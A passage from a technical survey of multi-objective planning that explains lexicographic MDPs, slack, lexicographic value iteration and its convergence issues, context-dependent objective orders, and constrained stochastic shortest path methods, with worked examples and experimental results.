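Independence helps explain why constrained MDPs behave differently. In Szepesvári's two-state example, the chance of starting on the right changes the best behaviour on the left. Independence rules this out, because what happens on the right is common to both lotteries. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, constrained MDPs violate independence and continuity, while lexicographic ones violate only continuity.

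This is consistent with the large-weight argument, because the axioms describe preferences that someone can state before knowing the environment. For any weight chosen that early, some environment offers a trade for which that weight gives the wrong choice. With $w = 10$, for example, the weighted sum favors giving up a tenth of a sample for two photographs. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may suffice for a specific task when the environment is known and fixed.

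### An optimal policy that no weights select

Wray and colleagues' Proposition 6 seems to conflict with the large-weight argument, even in a known environment. It states that weighted sums may be unable to produce the optimal policy of a lexicographic MDP (LMDP), their model in which the order of objectives can differ between groups of states. The proof uses four states in two pairs. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other state of the pair, and there is no slack.

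The rewards in the table below give the same thresholds as the proof. The agent earns a state's rewards whenever it ends a step there, and the weights are $w_1$ and $w_2 = 1 - w_1$.

| State | $R_1, R_2$ | Ranked first | $w_1 < ⅓$ | $⅓ < w_1 < ⅔$ | $w_1 > ⅔$ | LMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 2, 0 | $R_1$ | Leave | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| $s_2$ | 0, 1 | $R_2$ | Stay | Leave | Leave | Stay |
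| $s_3$ | 1, 0 | $R_1$ | Leave | Leave | Stay | Stay |
| $s_4$ | 0, 2 | $R_2$ | Stay | Stay | Leave | Stay |

In the LMDP, each state gives more of its own top-priority reward than its partner does, so the agent always stays. Under a weighted sum, the agent heads for whichever state of the pair has the higher weighted reward. In the first pair, $s_1$ is worth $2w_1$ and $s_2$ is worth $1 - w_1$, so staying in both is optimal only if $w_1$ is exactly ⅓. In the second pair, $w_1$ must be exactly ⅔. No weight satisfies both conditions, so no tie-breaking rule can make the agent stay in every state.

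The example depends on ranking the rewards differently in different states. If every state ranked $R_1$ first, the lexicographic policy would be the one in the column for $w_1 > ⅔$. If every state ranked $R_2$ first, it would be the one for $w_1 < ⅓$. The proposition also doesn't rule out scalar rewards in general, since a reward of 0 for staying and −1 for leaving makes the LMDP policy the only optimal one.

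Ranking the rewards differently in different states can also lower both of them. If the agent is equally likely to start in any of the four states, the LMDP policy of always staying earns an average of ¾ of each reward per step. Gathering in $s_1$ and $s_4$, as the weighted sum does when $w_1$ is ½, earns 1 of each. A weighted sum could never choose the LMDP policy here, because another policy earns more of both rewards. Whether that is a drawback of weights or of state-dependent orders depends on the application. A tired driver may have good reason to rank fatigue first, even if ranking time first in one state and fatigue first in another makes both worse on average.

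With slack, there may be no weights that produce the optimum, even when the objectives have the same order in every state. Wray (2019) proves in *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* that some problems with slack need randomised policies to reach their best value, whereas a weighted sum always has a deterministic optimal policy.

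## What did Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib add to strict ordering?

The lexicographic MDP (LMDP) of Wray and colleagues adds slack to strict ordering and lets the order depend on the state. In their driving example, a tired driver should take roads where the car can steer itself, however long the trip takes, while an alert driver should take the fastest route but might accept a few extra seconds for more automated driving. Wray and colleagues also mention manufacturing, where a planner might put quality first with no slack at critical stages, and cost first with some slack at other stages.

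### The seven components

An LMDP is a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \delta, \mathcal{S}, o\rangle$. The states $S$, actions $A$ and transition probabilities $T$ are those of an ordinary MDP. The other four components describe the preferences:

- $R = (R_1,\dots,R_k)$ contains one reward function for each objective.
- $\delta = (\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k)$ contains one slack for each objective, the total loss the planner may accept on it.
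- $\mathcal{S} = \{S_1,\dots,S_\ell\}$ is a partition, which puts every state into exactly one part.
- $o = (o_1,\dots,o_\ell)$ contains one order for each part, so that $o_j(1)$ is the most important objective in part $S_j$.

Slack is set for each objective rather than for each part, so ten seconds of slack on travel time applies in every part where time ranks above another objective. The driver's problem has two parts, the states in which the driver is tired and the states in which the driver is alert, so the state must include whether the driver is tired.

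### Lexicographic value iteration, line by line

Lexicographic value iteration (LVI) solves each part in turn and repeats until the parts agree with one another:

1. Set the value of every objective to zero in every state.
2. Begin a sweep by saving a copy of all the values, $V^{\text{fixed}}$.
3. Go through the parts one at a time and, within part $S_j$, through the objectives in the order $o_j$.
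4. For the current objective $i$, update the values of the states in $S_j$ until they change by less than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/\gamma$.
5. Remove the actions that lose more than an allowance $\eta_i$ on this objective, and pass the rest on to the next one.
6. After the last part, compare the values with those from the start of the sweep. If any has changed by more than the same threshold, begin another sweep.

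The update in step 4 is

$$V_i(s) \leftarrow \max_{a \in A_i(s)} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma \bar V_i(s')\right],$$

$$\bar V_i(s') = \begin{cases} V_i(s') & \text{if } s' \in S_j,\\ V_i^{\text{fixed}}(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

While the planner works on the alert states, it treats becoming tired at a given intersection as an exit that adds a known amount of time and fatigue, which it reads from the saved copy. Each part is then an ordinary planning problem, and pruning applies as before. Because every part uses the copy from the start of the sweep, the planner can solve the parts separately.

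The published listing needs a small repair. It starts with zeros in both of the value tables it compares, so its first test would end the algorithm immediately. An implementation has to run each loop at least once and keep separate copies of the values for the sweep and for the updates inside it.

### How much may each decision lose?

The slack $\delta_i$ limits a total, but the planner prunes one state at a time, so it needs an allowance for each decision. Wray and colleagues set it to

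$$\eta_i = (1-\gamma)\,\delta_i.$$

The sum of gaps from the proof of pruning shows why this is enough. Let $V_i^{\eta}$ be the value that LVI returns for objective $i$, and let $g_i(s,a) = V_i^{\eta}(s) - Q_i^{\eta}(s,a)$ be the loss from taking action $a$ once. An action survives only if $g_i(s,a) \le \eta_i$. For the final policy $\pi$, the same cancellation as before gives

$$V_i^{\eta}(s) - V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t g_i(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\eta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1-\gamma} = \delta_i.$$

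Wray and colleagues reach the same bound by expanding the Bellman equation step by step and subtracting $\eta_i$ each time.

In the field robot example, a discount factor of ½ and a slack of 2 samples allow a loss of 1 sample per decision. Staying at the pond loses exactly 1, so the planner now keeps that action, and the robot goes to the pond and stays there for the photographs. If it starts at the pond, it collects no samples instead of 2, which uses the whole slack. If it starts at the base, it loses only 1. With any slack below 2, the planner would rule out staying at the pond and send the robot to the ridge as before.

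The slack on a lower-ranked objective limits the loss from $V_i^{\eta}$, the best value the planner can get from the actions left by the higher-ranked objectives. This value can be lower than the best value the objective could have had alone.

The allowance per decision can be very small. At $\gamma = 0.99$, ten seconds of slack permits a loss of only a tenth of a second at each intersection, which rules out a single five-second detour even though the total slack would cover it. Wray and colleagues describe the bound as a worst-case guarantee that users can relax in practice. Miura (2022), in *Beyond Markov Decision Process with Scalar Markovian Rewards*, lists a lack of optimality guarantees as a weakness of Wray and colleagues' method.

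### When do the sweeps converge?

Within one part, the values converge by the usual argument for value iteration. The values outside the part are frozen and the set of allowed actions is fixed, so each update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The stopping threshold in step 4 then ensures that the values are within $\varepsilon$ of the solution.

The sweeps are harder, because solving one part changes the exit prices of the others. Wray and colleagues prove that LVI converges to a unique solution under an assumption they call proper partitions. For any two estimates $V$ and $W$ of the same objective, it requires a part $S_j$ such that

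$$\max_{s \notin S_j}\left|V^{\text{fixed}}(s) - W^{\text{fixed}}(s)\right| \;\le\; \max_{s \in S_j}\left|V(s) - W(s)\right|,$$

until that part has converged, after which its values must stay put. In other words, the part with the largest error settles first and later sweeps do not disturb it. Wray and colleagues give the example of a problem with a goal, where the part without the goal depends on the values of the part that contains it.

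This is plausible when the dependence runs one way. In the version of the driving problem in Wray's dissertation, a tired driver stays tired, so the values of the tired states don't depend on those of the alert states. The first sweep solves the tired part, the second solves the alert part using the correct values for the tired states, and a third confirms that nothing has changed. In general, if the agent can never return to a part it has left, LVI takes at most as many sweeps as there are parts, plus one to check.

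If the agent can go back and forth, LVI may never settle. A two-player game in Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, becomes an example when the two players' payoffs are treated as two rewards. There are two states, and in each one the agent can stay or move to the other. The rewards $(R_1, R_2)$ are:

- in state 1, (1, 0) for staying and (0, 3) for moving
- in state 2, (3, 1) for staying and (0, 0) for moving

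The discount factor is ¾. Suppose state 1 ranks $R_1$ first, state 2 ranks $R_2$ first, and there is no slack. LVI then produces the following pairs of values, with the value for $R_1$ listed first.

| Sweep | Action in state 1 | Values in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Values in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay | 4, 0 | Stay | 12, 4 |
| 2 | Move | 9, 6 | Stay | 12, 4 |
| 3 | Move | 9, 6 | Move | 6.75, 4.5 |
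| 4 | Move | 5.06, 6.38 | Move | 6.75, 4.5 |
| 5 | Move | 5.06, 6.38 | Move | 3.80, 4.78 |
| 6 | Stay | 4, 0 | Move | 3.80, 4.78 |
| 7 | Stay | 4, 0 | Stay | 12, 4 |

After the first sweep, state 2 is worth 12 under $R_1$, so moving there from state 1 is worth ¾ × 12 = 9, more than the 4 from staying. Once the policy moves in state 1, that state is worth 6 under $R_2$, so moving becomes better than staying in state 2 as well (¾ × 6 = 4.5, against 4). But if the agent moves in both states, it earns no $R_1$. After a few sweeps the values reflect this, and the policy switches back to staying, first in state 1 and then in state 2. The values after sweep 7 are the same as after sweep 1, so the pattern repeats forever.

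For each of the four combinations of actions, one of the states could do better on its own top-ranked reward by switching actions, so neither greater precision nor updating the states in a different order would help. Having a goal in one part is not enough either. If state 2 also had an exit to a goal with no reward, LVI would never choose it because staying in state 2 is always worth at least 4 under $R_2$, so the table would be the same.

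Zinkevich and colleagues also generated batches of 1,000 random games in which two players control alternate states. In the worst batches, about 5% of the games had no stable combination of deterministic actions, and value iteration failed to find one in some of the others. An LMDP with two rewards, two orders and no slack has much the same structure. But the rewards in these games were random, so the rate could be quite different for objectives such as time and fatigue.

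### The Nash equilibrium result

Wray and colleagues also connect LMDPs to game theory. They treat each part of the partition as a player that chooses an action for every state in that part. They prove that the policy from LVI is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no player can gain by changing only its own choices.

The result says little because of how they define the payoffs. For each part $z$, they pick one state $s_z$ and one objective $i_z$, and set the payoff to

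$$u_z = \min\left\{V_{i_z}^{\pi}(s_z),\; V_{i_z}^{\eta}(s_z) - \delta_{i_z}\right\}.$$

The second term is a cap, and the slack rule guarantees that LVI's policy reaches it. Every player therefore has the highest payoff the game allows, which makes the policy an equilibrium. Suppose the best expected time in a driving problem is 300 seconds and the slack is 10 seconds. Every policy whose expected time is 310 seconds or less then has a time payoff of −310, including the fastest one. Any policy within the slack on every objective would also be an equilibrium, even if it did nothing to improve the lower-ranked objectives.

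Without the cap or any slack, knowing that no part can do better on its top-ranked objective by changing its own actions would be informative, but no deterministic policy in the two-state example has that property. The theorem also takes the values returned by LVI as given, so it applies only when LVI converges.

### Driving in ten cities

Wray and colleagues tested LVI on OpenStreetMap data for sections of ten US cities. A state records the previous and current intersections, whether the driver is tired, and whether the car is driving itself. At each intersection the planner chooses a road and, if the speed limit is at least 30 miles per hour, whether to turn on autonomous driving. An alert driver becomes tired with probability 0.1 at each step.

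The time cost of a road is the seconds spent on it plus five for traffic lights, turns and other delays. The fatigue cost is proportional to the time on the road if the driver is tired and driving manually, and a tiny constant otherwise. Time ranks first when the driver is alert, with ten seconds of slack, and fatigue ranks first when the driver is tired.

On a map of the area north of Boston Common, the resulting policy takes a fairly direct route when the driver is alert and a longer one on roads suitable for autonomous driving when the driver is tired. This is the intended behaviour, but in only one example. Wray and colleagues do not compare the time and fatigue of LVI's policies with those from a weighted sum or a strict order, so the experiment does not show how much difference the slack made.

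They do compare run times, which are in seconds below for five of the cities.

| City | States | Weighted sum, CPU | LVI, CPU | LVI, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 400 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Austin | 1,880 | 99.4 | 433.3 | 29.8 |
| San Francisco | 2,016 | 4,235.8 | 4,685.7 | 159.4 |
| Los Angeles | 2,188 | 118.7 | 273.5 | 37.8 |
| New York | 3,608 | 14,521.8 | 16,218.5 | 525.7 |

For New York, LVI took four and a half hours on an ordinary processor, about 12% longer than the weighted sum. A graphics card, which can update many states at once, cut this to under nine minutes. This gain comes from the hardware, not the lexicographic method, since a weighted-sum planner could also use a graphics card. For Chicago, the smallest problem, the card was slightly slower than the processor. The number of states is a poor guide to run time, since San Francisco had fewer states than Los Angeles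 but took 17 times as long.

### When the planner cannot see the state

The driving model treats the driver's tiredness as known. Wray and Zilberstein dropped this assumption the same year in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives noisy observations instead of the state. It keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation. In their version of the driving problem, the car's location is always known, but its observation of whether the driver is tired is correct only 75% of the time.

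Slack matters more in a partially observable MDP than in an ordinary one. Suppose one route takes 100 seconds and another takes $90 + 20p$ seconds, where $p$ is the probability that the driver is tired. The expected times tie only when $p$ is exactly ½. With two seconds of slack, both routes remain candidates whenever $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, the value of a fixed plan is a linear function of the belief, and two plans rarely have exactly the same value at the agent's current belief. Wray and Zilberstein conclude that without slack, the planner would often optimise the first objective and ignore the rest.

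They extend LVI to beliefs and prove that the same allowance, $(1-\gamma)\delta_i$, keeps the total loss within $\delta_i$. Exact planning over all beliefs is usually too expensive, so they also give a point-based version, which computes values only for a finite sample of beliefs. This introduces an approximation error, and they reduce the allowance to make room for it:

$$\eta_i = \max\left\{0,\; (1-\gamma)\delta_i - \frac{R_i^{\max} - R_i^{\min}}{1-\gamma}\, d_B\right\}.$$

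Here $d_B$ is the largest distance from any possible belief to the nearest sampled one, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the slack is ten seconds and the time to drive a road varies by 20 seconds, the allowance is $1 - 200\,d_B$. It is positive only if every possible belief is less than 0.005 from a sampled one. With a coarser sample, the allowance is zero and the proof no longer guarantees a loss of at most ten seconds, because its bound on the approximation error alone exceeds ten seconds.

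$d_B$ takes a lot of computation, so Wray and Zilberstein estimate it from the distances among the sampled beliefs. This estimate cannot exceed the true value, so the allowance can be too large and the guarantee does not strictly carry over to the algorithm they ran.

Their tests used smaller maps of the same ten cities. For Seattle, with 432 states, ten steps of planning took 497 seconds on an ordinary processor, while 500 steps took 48 seconds on a graphics card. Per step, the card was between 195 and 585 times as fast in the eight cities where they ran both. They note that the two programs stored their data differently, which may account for some of the speedup.

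This model uses one order of objectives for all beliefs. Wray and Zilberstein left belief-dependent orders to future work, noting that the earlier version had needed the assumption about partitions. Wray's dissertation also defines the LMDP with a single order, as a special case of a model in which the objectives form a graph instead of a chain.

### Orders that depend on context

Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, return to state-dependent orders. They object that the 2015 model offers no principled way to choose the parts, uses the same rewards in all of them, and cannot resolve conflicts between them. In their model, each state belongs to a context, such as a highway, a city street or a construction zone, and the context determines both the order of the objectives and the rewards. The designer also ranks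 the contexts, so if a road is both a city street and a construction zone, the higher-ranked context applies.

Their planner solves the whole problem once for each context, as if that context applied in every state. Each run of LVI uses a single order, so the difficulty with partitions does not arise. The planner then builds a combined policy by giving each state the action from its own context's solution.

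The combined policy may loop forever. Suppose a car can reach its destination from either a highway junction or a city junction, and can also drive between the two. In the highway context, time ranks first, and the fastest route goes through the city junction. In the city context, pedestrian safety ranks first, and the safest route goes back through the highway junction. Either plan alone would reach the destination, but under the combined policy the car drives back and forth between the junctions without ever arriving.

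To detect this, Rustagi and colleagues evaluate the combined policy with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. A state has a value of zero exactly when the policy can never reach the goal from it, which they call a conflict. Their resolver finds the lowest-ranked context among the conflicting states. It keeps the actions of all higher-ranked contexts and solves the remaining ones again, from the highest-ranked to the lowest. If a conflict remains, it adds the next context up and solves again. In the example, if the city context ranks higher, the city junction keeps its action. The resolver then solves the highway context again with that action fixed, and the new policy takes the slower highway route to the destination.

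Rustagi and colleagues prove that the resolver removes all conflicts, assuming that a conflict-free policy exists under the ranking of contexts. This assumption must require more than the existence of a route to the goal. If a context ranks saving battery power first and standing still uses none, solving that context again will always make the robot stand still, and the algorithm will return a policy that still has a conflict.

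The test also detects only policies that cannot reach the goal. In the two-state example above, ranking $R_1$ first everywhere gives a policy that moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there, while ranking $R_2$ first everywhere gives one that always moves. The combined policy therefore moves in both states and earns no $R_1$, although staying in state 1 could earn 4. If every action also had a tiny chance of ending at a goal, the test would find no conflict.

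Rustagi and colleagues tested their method on simulations of a sample-collecting underwater robot, a warehouse robot and a taxi. Each cell below gives the percentage of conflicts, followed by the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDP, one context after another | 40.4 / 39.2 | 34.2 / 28.3 | 13.1 / 88.7 |
| Combined policy, no resolver | 19.8 / 88.4 | 34.2 / 83.0 | 6.7 / 95.2 |
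| Combined policy with resolver | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Resolver, learned contexts | 0 / 97.2 | 0 / 96.4 | 0 / 62.8 |

The first row is their own adaptation of the LMDP, which plans for the contexts in descending order of rank, so it does not measure how often the original LVI would fail. The second and third rows differ only in the resolver, so they make a cleaner comparison. Without the resolver, a physical robot also failed to reach the goal in trials in a mock warehouse.

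In the last row, the planner was not given the context for each state and had to infer it from ten expert trajectories per problem. It compared the expert's actions with each context's policy and chose the most probable context, breaking ties in favor of the higher-ranked one. The taxi reached its goal in only 62.8% of runs on average, with wide variation, even though the test found no conflicts. Rustagi and colleagues attribute the failures to states assigned the wrong context. The test requires only that a policy have some chance of reaching the goal from every state, and the resulting policies met that requirement but often failed to reach the goal.

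## What does slack guarantee, and what does it cost to compute?

A slack of ten minutes can limit the expected loss from the start state, the expected loss from every state, or the loss at each decision. Miura et al. and Skalse et al. limit only the loss from the start state. Lexicographic value iteration (LVI) limits the loss at each decision to $(1-\gamma)\delta$, which keeps the total loss within $\delta$ from every state.

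Limiting the loss only from the start state gives the planner the most freedom. Wray proves that, if the earlier objectives leave the same policies to choose from, every policy within the limit per decision is also within the limit from every state, and therefore within the limit from the start. With no slack, limits from the start and from every state lead to the same values from the start, but with slack the two limits can differ a great deal. Suppose a driver has one chance in a hundred of finding a bridge closed. A policy could lose 1,000 minutes when the bridge is closed and still lose only ten on average from the start. A ten-minute limit from every state would rule this policy out, although the same limit from the start would allow it.

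### One detour, ten minutes of slack

Suppose the driver of a delivery van can either pay a single toll or take a detour that adds three minutes. Time ranks above money, with ten minutes of slack and a discount factor of 0.95. As with the five-second detour in the previous section, the total slack would cover this detour, but LVI removes it because it allows a loss of only $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ minutes at each decision. The driver therefore pays the toll, however high it is.

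*Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* (Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) showed that this kind of local restriction can produce policies arbitrarily worse than an optimal policy. In the van example, the excess cost is the toll, which has no upper limit.

Raising the allowance to three minutes would permit the detour, but it would also remove the guarantee. If the van passed a toll gate at every step, it could take every detour and lose $3/0.05 = 60$ minutes in discounted time. A planner that limits the total loss instead could send the van on the detour at every seventh gate, starting with the first, and lose about 9.9 minutes, or at each gate with probability 1/6 and lose exactly ten in expectation. The allowance of half a minute uses the full slack only when the van can lose half a minute at every step.

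A stochastic shortest path problem (SSP) has no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$ and the formula gives an allowance of zero however large the slack is. A planner can still choose a positive allowance by hand, but then the formula no longer limits the total loss.

The same issue arises in constrained MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities. In an example from *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), the policy found by restricting the actions at each step earns a reward of 0, while the policy found by a linear program that limits the expected total earns ½.

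### A sequence of constrained problems

Pineda and colleagues' alternative is to solve one constrained MDP per objective. Miura and colleagues apply the same procedure to SSPs, where the problem for objective $i$ is

$$V_i^* = \min_{\pi} V_i^{\pi}(s_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_j^{\pi}(s_0) \le V_j^* + \delta_j \ \text{ for all } j < i.$$

The first problem is unconstrained. Each problem's optimum, plus its slack, then becomes a limit in all later problems, and the policy that solves the last problem is the answer.

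The commuter from the first section has three routes, with expected times of 30, 40 and 45 minutes and fatigue scores of 9, 6 and 1. Suppose the motorway also has a £4 toll. The commuter ranks time first with a slack of 6 minutes, fatigue second with a slack of 0.7 points, and the toll last.

| Minimise | Limits | Best policy | Optimum | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | None | Town | 30 | 36 |
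| Fatigue | Time ≤ 36 | Town 60%, motorway 40% | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Toll | Time ≤ 36, fatigue ≤ 6.5 | Town 50%, ring road 30%, motorway 20% | £0.80 | – |

Miura and colleagues point out that more slack on one objective can make a lower-ranked objective worse. In the commuter example, if the time slack increases to 9 minutes, the lowest possible fatigue falls to 4.2, so the fatigue limit falls to 4.9. The commuter must then use the motorway 40% of the time, which doubles the expected toll to £1.60.

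Each problem in the sequence is a linear program like the one for strict ranking, but with costs instead of rewards and no discounting. It minimises $\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C_i(s,a)$, where $x(s,a)$ is again the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The visits must be consistent as before, but the line that fixed each higher-ranked objective at its optimum now allows for slack:

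$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C_j(s,a) \le V_j^* + \delta_j \quad\text{for all } j < i.$$

Schmalz and Trevizan (2024), in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, describe this kind of program as a flow through a network of pipes. One unit enters at the start state, divides according to the policy and transition probabilities, and leaves at the goal. The slack constraints limit the flow's total cost, so the planner can use the slack wherever it helps most.

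Conversely, a constrained MDP is equivalent to a lexicographic problem with slack. If the constraint limits the first cost to 36 and the lowest achievable value is 30, the slack is 6. Li and Sun credit Pineda and colleagues with this observation and conclude that an efficient method for lexicographic problems with slack would also solve constrained ones. They leave open whether their backward algorithm for problems with a fixed number of steps can be extended to handle slack. The extension is difficult because the slack available at one step depends on how much slack the policy uses at the others.

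### Why the best policy may be random

Miura and colleagues give an example with two paths from the start to the goal. The upper path has a cost of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the lower path has a cost of 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The lowest possible first cost is 0, so a slack of 0.3 allows a first cost of up to 0.3. A deterministic policy must then take the upper path, which has a second cost of 1. A randomized policy can take the lower path with probability 0.3 and the upper path with probability 0.7, which meets the limit with an expected first cost of 0.3 and lowers the expected second cost to 0.7.

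LVI cannot find this policy because it searches only deterministic ones. Maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives cannot single it out either, because some deterministic policy always achieves the maximum.

The limit applies to the average, not to each run. In this example, 30% of runs have a first cost of 1, more than three times the slack. Schmalz and Trevizan give a more striking case, with three ways of making a trip:

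| Speed | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

The aim is to spend as little money as possible while keeping expected fuel and expected time at 5 or less. The best policy goes slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4. On average, it costs 2.6 in money and uses 4.2 in fuel and 5 in time. But every slow trip exceeds the time limit, and every fast trip exceeds the fuel limit. Going at medium speed satisfies both limits on every trip, though it costs 7.

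Many users would prefer medium speed. Schmalz and Trevizan mention other reasons to avoid random policies, such as aviation rules that may forbid them and the difficulty of coordinating several agents that each choose at random. Miura and colleagues add that a deterministic policy can be useful when people need to interpret it.

### The difficulty of avoiding random choices

The linear program finds the best randomized policy in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Miura and colleagues credit Pineda and colleagues with the proof, which uses an earlier result for constrained MDPs.

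The toll gate example again shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a route passes three gates, with no discounting and a time slack of ten minutes. The detour at gate A takes six minutes and saves £9. The detours at gates B and C each take five minutes and save £7. Detour A saves the most per minute, but it leaves only four minutes, too few for another detour. The best deterministic plan skips it and takes the other two, saving £14.

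With three gates, the planner can check all eight combinations, but each extra gate doubles the number. Choosing the best combination is a knapsack problem, the NP-hard problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. The problem becomes easy if the planner can use random choices. For example, the driver can always take detour A and take detour B with probability 0.8, which on average uses exactly ten minutes and saves £14.60.

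To get a deterministic policy, a planner must also rule out random choices at every stage. In the commuter's problem, the fatigue limit of 6.5 came from a random mix of routes, and no single route satisfies both that limit and the 36-minute limit. If the planner allows only single routes from the beginning, it must choose the town route.

One way to find the best deterministic policy is to add a yes-or-no variable $\Delta(s,a)$ for each action in each state, allow at most one "yes" per state, and require $x(s,a) \le M\,\Delta(s,a)$, so that an action marked "no" receives no flow. Schmalz and Trevizan adapt this method from constrained MDPs to SSPs, where the constant $M$ is hard to choose because it must be at least the expected number of visits to any state under the best policy, which can be very large. For example, in a chain of ten states where each action moves forward with probability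 0.1 and otherwise returns the agent to the beginning, the agent visits the first state ten billion times on average before reaching the goal.

A very large $M$ can slow the solver and cause numerical errors. Schmalz and Trevizan therefore begin with a small value and increase it until the program finds a policy. The cost of that policy gives an upper bound on the number of visits under the best policy, so they can set $M$ safely and solve the program again. They also combine the method with heuristic search. In their experiments, it outperformed the other planners on problems whose limits are hard to satisfy together.

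Another option is to accept a nearly optimal policy. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that computes near-optimal deterministic policies for a broad class of constraints, including limits on expected totals. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the precision required. This is consistent with the NP-hardness result, which concerns exact optimality.

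### Does the optimal policy reach the goal?

Slack could in principle lead a planner to delay finishing forever if that improved a lower-ranked objective. Miura and colleagues' theorem rules this out under the same two assumptions as for strict ranking: a proper policy exists, and every improper policy has infinite first cost from the start state.

The proof starts with the first problem in the sequence, an ordinary SSP, which has a proper optimal policy under these assumptions. That policy satisfies the limit in the second problem, because the limit is the policy's first cost plus a nonnegative slack. In the same way, the solution to each problem satisfies all the limits in the next, so every problem is feasible. Any policy that satisfies the limits has a first cost of at most $V_1^* + \delta_1$, which is finite, so the policy must be proper.

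The lower-ranked costs can be negative around a loop. Suppose a racing car can drive extra laps before it finishes, and each lap adds 1 to the first cost and subtracts 1 from the second. With a slack of 5, the best policy drives five extra laps on average. It can start another lap with probability 5/6 each time it passes the finish, and it still stops with probability one. If laps added nothing to the first cost, the second assumption would fail and the car could circle forever.

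### Searching part of the state space

The linear program has a variable for every action in every state, even states that no good policy would visit. To avoid this, Miura and colleagues solve the constrained problems with I-dual, an existing heuristic search algorithm. I-dual begins with only the start state and repeats four steps:

1. Treat every state at the edge of the explored region as a temporary goal, with an estimate of each cost from there to the real goal.
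2. Solve the linear program for the explored region.
3. Expand the edge states that the resulting policy can reach, adding their actions and next states.
4. Stop when the policy no longer reaches any unexpanded state.

If the estimates never exceed the true costs, the final policy is optimal for the whole problem, because the search never rules out a better route through an unexplored state by overestimating its cost.

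Better estimates reduce the number of states the search must explore. The first problem in the sequence has no limits, so Miura and colleagues solve it with LRTDP or LAO*, two standard search algorithms for ordinary SSPs. They modify these algorithms to keep lower bounds on all the costs, not just the first, and use the bounds as estimates in the later problems. This method requires all costs to be non-negative, although the theorem on proper policies doesn't require that.

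### How much better, and how fast?

Miura and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of problem:

- In RaceTrack, which Pineda and colleagues had introduced in a version with several objectives, a car controls its speed in two directions. The costs are time, changes of velocity and entering unsafe locations, in that order.
- In SearchRescue, a vehicle must find a survivor on a grid and bring them to safety. One survivor's location is known, and other locations may also contain survivors. Time ranks above fuel.
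- In route and engine planning, a hybrid car chooses its roads and when to run its petrol engine. Travel time ranks first, then energy, then the number of times the engine switches on or off. The map covers the area around Amherst, Massachusetts, with synthetic data.

They first compared the policies with those from LVI. On a small SearchRescue problem, LVI's costs jumped suddenly as the allowance increased, while the optimal random policies traded time for fuel more gradually. On one racetrack, LVI failed to give up any time to improve the other objectives, but those objectives differed only slightly as a result. On the other two tracks, both methods had similar costs, though LVI's fluctuated more. Local restriction did reasonably well on these tracks, although it can be arbitrarily bad in theory.

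The comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from local restriction, because the optimal policies could also randomise and LVI's could not. The plots also use the same numbers for the total slack and the allowance per decision, even though a total slack of 1 is stricter than an allowance of 1 at every decision.

The second set of tests compared planning times. The table gives the times in seconds with a slack of 1 on each higher-ranked objective, and the number of states that the full linear program and the LAO* version generated.

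| Problem | Full linear program | I-dual alone | With LRTDP | With LAO* | States, full program | States, LAO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaceTrack, "blank" | 812.6 | 30.0 | 51.4 | 26.0 | 74,636 | 3,429 |
| RaceTrack, "sym" | 142.3 | 193.1 | 67.1 | 47.7 | 61,862 | 3,803 |
| RaceTrack, "track1" | 84.7 | 187.0 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 14,270 | 7,818 |
| Amherst to Northampton | 195.4 | 82.7 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 34,777 | 2,605 |
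| Northampton to Holyoke | 83.5 | 49.0 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 34,945 | 2,241 |

Search helps most when a good policy needs only a small part of the state space. On the "blank" track, the LAO* version generated less than 5% of the states and was about 31 times as fast as the full program. On "track1", it generated more than half of the states and saved almost no time, because it had to solve a new linear program after each expansion. I-dual alone was slower than the full program on two of the three tracks, so the better estimates mattered.

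The largest gains came in SearchRescue. On five-by-five grids, the full linear program solved none of the problems within the limits of 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory. In one group of 30 problems with about 88 million states each, the search methods solved 26 to 28 with a slack of 1. On the problems that every search method solved, they generated about 3,500 to 4,400 states on average. In the hardest group, they solved 17 to 21 of 30.

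Schmalz and Trevizan (2025) later tried to avoid the growing linear programs by using weighted sums of the costs, in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*. In the two-path example, equal weights make the paths tie, and a planner can then mix them 0.3/0.7 to meet the limit, although no weights select that mixture on their own.

### What changes with no slack

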